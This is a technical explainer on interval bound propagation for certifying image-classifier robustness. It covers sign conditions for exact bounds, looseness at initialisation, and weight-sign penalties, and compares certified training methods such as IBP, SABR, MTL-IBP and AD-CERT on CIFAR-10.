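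Mao and colleagues give the condition under which IBP is exact for two linear layers with no activation between them. Each path from an input to an output passes through one hidden neuron and contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input-output pair, these products are all at least zero or all at most zero. Non-negative weights are the simplest way to meet this condition, but not the only one.

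The two networks below have weights of the same sizes and differ only in their signs. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (1, 2; 1, −1) | (1, −2; −1, 1) |
| W₂ | (1, 1; 2, −1) | (1, −1; −2, 1) |
| Absolute values of W₂W₁ | (2, 1; 1, 5) | (2, 3; 3, 5) |
| Product of the absolute values | (2, 3; 3, 5) | (2, 3; 3, 5) |
| True output radii for ε = 1 | 3 and 6 | 5 and 8 |
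| IBP output radii for ε = 1 | 5 and 8 | 5 and 8 |

In network A, the two routes from the second input to the first output have weight products of 2 and −1. The true effect is 1, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 3. Network B has twice as many negative weights, yet IBP is exact because no two routes between the same input and output have opposite signs.

IBP is still exact under the condition if an increasing activation, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, follows the first layer. For each output bound, IBP combines the lowest values of some hidden neurons with the highest values of others, and the condition ensures that all these values occur at the same corner of the box.

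### Why few signs are free

Suppose a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights. The sign of the route from input j to output i through a hidden neuron is the sign of the incoming weight times the sign of the outgoing weight. Each hidden neuron therefore has a d × d table of signs, where each entry is the product of its row's sign and its column's sign. The condition requires all hidden neurons to have the same table.

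Flipping all d row signs and all d column signs at once leaves the signs in W₂W₁ unchanged, so training can set only 2d − 1 of those d² signs freely, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. Where any two rows cross any two columns, three of the four signs determine the fourth.

This severely limits what a classifier can compute. If one input pushes two scores in the same direction, every other input must also either raise both or lower both. In a linear classifier of handwritten digits, a bright pixel at the top may support both "0" and "8". A bright pixel in the centre would then have to support both or count against both, although it is evidence for "8" and against "0".

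Zero weights relax the restriction on signs. For example, if W₁ is the identity matrix, each input reaches each output by a single path, so IBP is exact whatever the signs in W₂.

### How loose IBP is before training

Mao and colleagues measure IBP's propagation tightness by dividing the radius of the smallest box that contains the outputs by the radius of IBP's box. This is the inverse of the enclosure ratio, so 1 still means the bounds are exact, but smaller values mean they are looser. For network A, the tightness is 0.6 for the first output and 0.75 for the second.

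Training starts from random weights, so the routes between an input and an output have random signs. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows like √n, while the sum of their sizes grows like n. For two linear layers with normally distributed weights and n hidden neurons, the ratio of the average radii is close to

√(π/(2n))

With 500 hidden neurons, this ratio is about 0.056, so IBP's box is about 18 times too wide. Starting with smaller weights does not help, because it shrinks both radii by the same factor.

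Tightness falls exponentially with depth because each further pair of layers contributes another such factor. For six linear layers of width 500, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. *T4V* (Lin, Ivanov et al., 2022) shows the same effect with a square that each layer rotates by 45°, using a matrix with just one negative entry. After eight layers, the square is back where it started. But IBP encloses it in a new upright box at every layer, which multiplies the radius by √2, so the final box is 16 times too wide.

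### Why the theory covers ReLU networks only locally

The tightness of a ReLU network varies with the input, because different neurons are on at different inputs. If no neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero at a given input, every neuron stays on or stays off throughout a small enough box around that input. The network is linear in that box, so the formula for linear networks applies once the neurons that are off are removed. With random weights, about half are off, which raises the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of about √2.

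On a larger box, some neurons change state and the local value is only an approximation. Mao and colleagues compared the approximation with the exact tightness, computed by mixed-integer programming, on small convolutional networks. On MNIST, the average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the local value was about 1.2% too high for a network trained with IBP.

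ReLU can also make IBP exact on a whole box when the signs alone would not. On [−1, 1], the second neuron of ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x − 5) is always off, so nothing cancels and IBP gives the exact range, [1, 3]. Sigmoid neurons are never completely off, so for σ(x + 2) − σ(x − 5) IBP gives about [0.713, 0.950], while the true range is about [0.729, 0.935], a tightness of 0.87. With one hidden layer of sigmoids, any two routes of opposite sign between the same input and output make IBP at least slightly loose on every box in which that input varies.

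### A penalty on negative weights

Lin and colleagues change the signs in the most direct way, by penalising negative weights during training. Their general method, training for verification (T4V), is to find a property that makes a network easier to verify and add a term to the training loss that rewards it. For verifiers that work by sampling, they suggest a low Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. The only property they test is that all or most weights in a layer have the same sign.

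This is stricter than exact IBP requires, since network B violates it. The penalty for each layer is

0.9 × (size of the negative weights) + 0.1 × (size of the positive weights)

where "size" is the square root of the sum of squares. Training minimises α times the original loss plus 1 − α times the sum of these penalties. In the trained networks, the negative weights were close to zero.

Lin and colleagues tested ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a verifier that combines interval bounds with linear programming and case splits. They drew 200 test images, kept those that the network classified correctly and counted how many the verifier settled within 60 seconds on MNIST or 120 seconds on CIFAR-10. They do not report running times or compare activation functions.

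As the penalty grew, the share of settled images rose to as much as 90% on MNIST networks with two hidden layers. Accuracy usually fell a little, and fell more with five hidden layers, but a small penalty gave much of the benefit with little loss of accuracy. The trend was the same on CIFAR-10, with more variation between training runs.

A verifier can also reach a verdict on an image by finding a counterexample, so a fragile network could score well on this measure. Lin and colleagues therefore attacked 1,000 images with projected gradient descent. The penalty made ordinarily trained networks more resistant to the attack. When added to IBP training on MNIST, it still helped the verifier but reduced both accuracy and robustness.

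The experiments do not isolate the effect of the signs. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which makes a network less sensitive to its input, and the experiments compare these networks with ones trained without any penalty. A comparison with networks trained under a penalty that treats both signs alike would have shown how much of the gain comes from smaller weights.

### How IBP training removes cancellation

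For each training image, IBP training propagates a box through the network and computes a lower bound on the margin over every rival class. It then applies the usual classification loss to these bounds instead of the network's real margins. The training objective has no explicit term for weight signs.

In a linear network, the predictions depend on W₂W₁, while the width of IBP's box depends on |W₂||W₁|. Training can therefore reduce the width without changing the predictions by removing paths whose contributions cancel. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, showing that under certain conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the box never lowers the tightness. They checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

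To test the effect, a small ReLU network was trained on CIFAR-10 with many different radii. With IBP training, tightness rose with the radius, reaching 0.98. Tightness hardly changed with adversarial training, which uses the worst images that an attack finds in each box.

They also compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network. COLT does not use IBP bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial image instead of the whole input box.

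| Method | Radius | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
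| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. At both radii, accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 8/255, IBP training brings the network close to exact propagation, but accuracy is 27 percentage points lower than with adversarial training.

At 2/255, the networks with low tightness have higher certified accuracy. The COLT and IBP-R accuracies come from earlier publications, so differences in tuning or verification may contribute to the gap. But Mao and colleagues trained and verified the SABR and IBP networks themselves, and SABR's certified accuracy was 6.4 points higher than IBP's, with less than a quarter of the tightness.

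Near-exact IBP is therefore enough to prove whatever robustness a network has, but it isn't necessary. Mao and colleagues used a branch-and-bound verifier, which can account for much of the cancellation that IBP misses. At 8/255, the two networks with the tightest IBP bounds have the highest certified accuracy, probably because a larger box gives the verifier more cases to search.

Verification still requires a minimum amount of this training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that resisted a strong set of attacks at 2/255 on 72.4% of images. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten.

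Changing the size of SABR's small box moves the method between the two extremes. Mao and colleagues found that shrinking it from the full input box raised both accuracy and certified accuracy, until its radius was 0.4 times the full radius and tightness fell below 0.5. Shrinking it beyond that point reduced certified accuracy.

### Wide networks suit IBP better than deep ones

At random initialisation, extra width lowers tightness gradually, while extra depth lowers it exponentially. Training has to undo this looseness, so extra depth should do more harm than extra width. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers. It kept rising as width increased from half to 16 times the standard value, but by less and less.

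On test images, the gains from width were small. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%. The paper says extra width helped in every setting, but its table shows a slight drop for IBP at 8/255, from 34.2% to 34.0%.

### Certified training in 2026

Current methods combine adversarial training with IBP. One, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and the IBP loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the loss on attacked images with a comparison to a "teacher" network that has already been trained adversarially. A second network is trained to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

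These are its CIFAR-10 results for a seven-layer convolutional network, except for SortNet, which has its own architecture:

| Method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.7% | about 0% | 73.6% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
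| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At radius 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 9 points more than plain IBP and is 12 points more accurate. At 8/255, it certifies only half a point more. SortNet does much better at that radius. It does not use ReLU, and its design guarantees that no output changes by more than the input does.

The best weight for the IBP term can be very small. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the researchers tried weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

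Small differences between methods may come from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran three automated searches of 100 trials each for every method and benchmark. They compared each method's best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy rather than a single result. At radius 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best trade-offs. At radius 8/255, each of the four methods compared was best for some part of the range, and plain IBP was among the best where ordinary accuracy had priority. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

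Researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use for the final score, as in the benchmark behind the IBP and MTL-IBP rows above. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the trade-offs were always worse. A half-point difference between published figures at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Low tightness also makes verification slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours and showed the same trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues argue that training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

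### Sigmoid and tanh under certified training

The comparisons by Mao and colleagues and the two 2026 studies all centre on ReLU networks, so they do not show whether another activation would do better. IBP training requires only that the activation be increasing. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and linear relaxation for the final bound. The paper focuses on ReLU but notes that the method also works with sigmoids.

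CROWN finds some of its tangents for sigmoids by binary search, but training with linear relaxation needs explicit, differentiable formulas. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) derives such formulas for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Its method computes a linear lower bound on each margin over a box of radius ε. Dividing the bound's value at the original input by the sum of its absolute slopes gives a distance d, and the smaller of ε and d is a certified radius. An image that fails the test at ε can therefore still get a smaller guarantee, and training rewards larger distances.

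Some evidence suggests that ReLU is not the ideal activation for IBP training. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) observed in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that most ReLU neurons become "dead" during this training, meaning they are off throughout the input box. A dead neuron adds nothing to the width of IBP's box, so switching neurons off is an easy way to reduce the loss. However, it may leave the network less able to represent complicated functions.

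Lyu and colleagues replaced ReLU with ParamRamp, a ramp function with adjustable parameters that gives neurons more varied states. Networks with ParamRamp achieved the best verified robustness at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. So the choice of activation can affect verified robustness under certified training, though ParamRamp is not a sigmoid.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compared activations more directly, using networks trained to mark out a region of states that a controlled system can be kept from leaving. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and used ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. In two tasks, the three activations gave safe regions of similar size, and the ReLU networks trained fastest. Verifying the ReLU networks took at most 15 seconds in one task and 274 seconds in the other, while the sigmoid and tanh networks were still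 unverified after three hours.

This gap is due to the verifiers as well as the activations. The ReLU networks were checked with a method designed for them, and the others with the general-purpose solvers dReal and Z3. In a third task, docking a spacecraft, the ReLU network passed verification within four hours. The tanh network failed because it violated the safety condition, so a faster verifier would not have helped.
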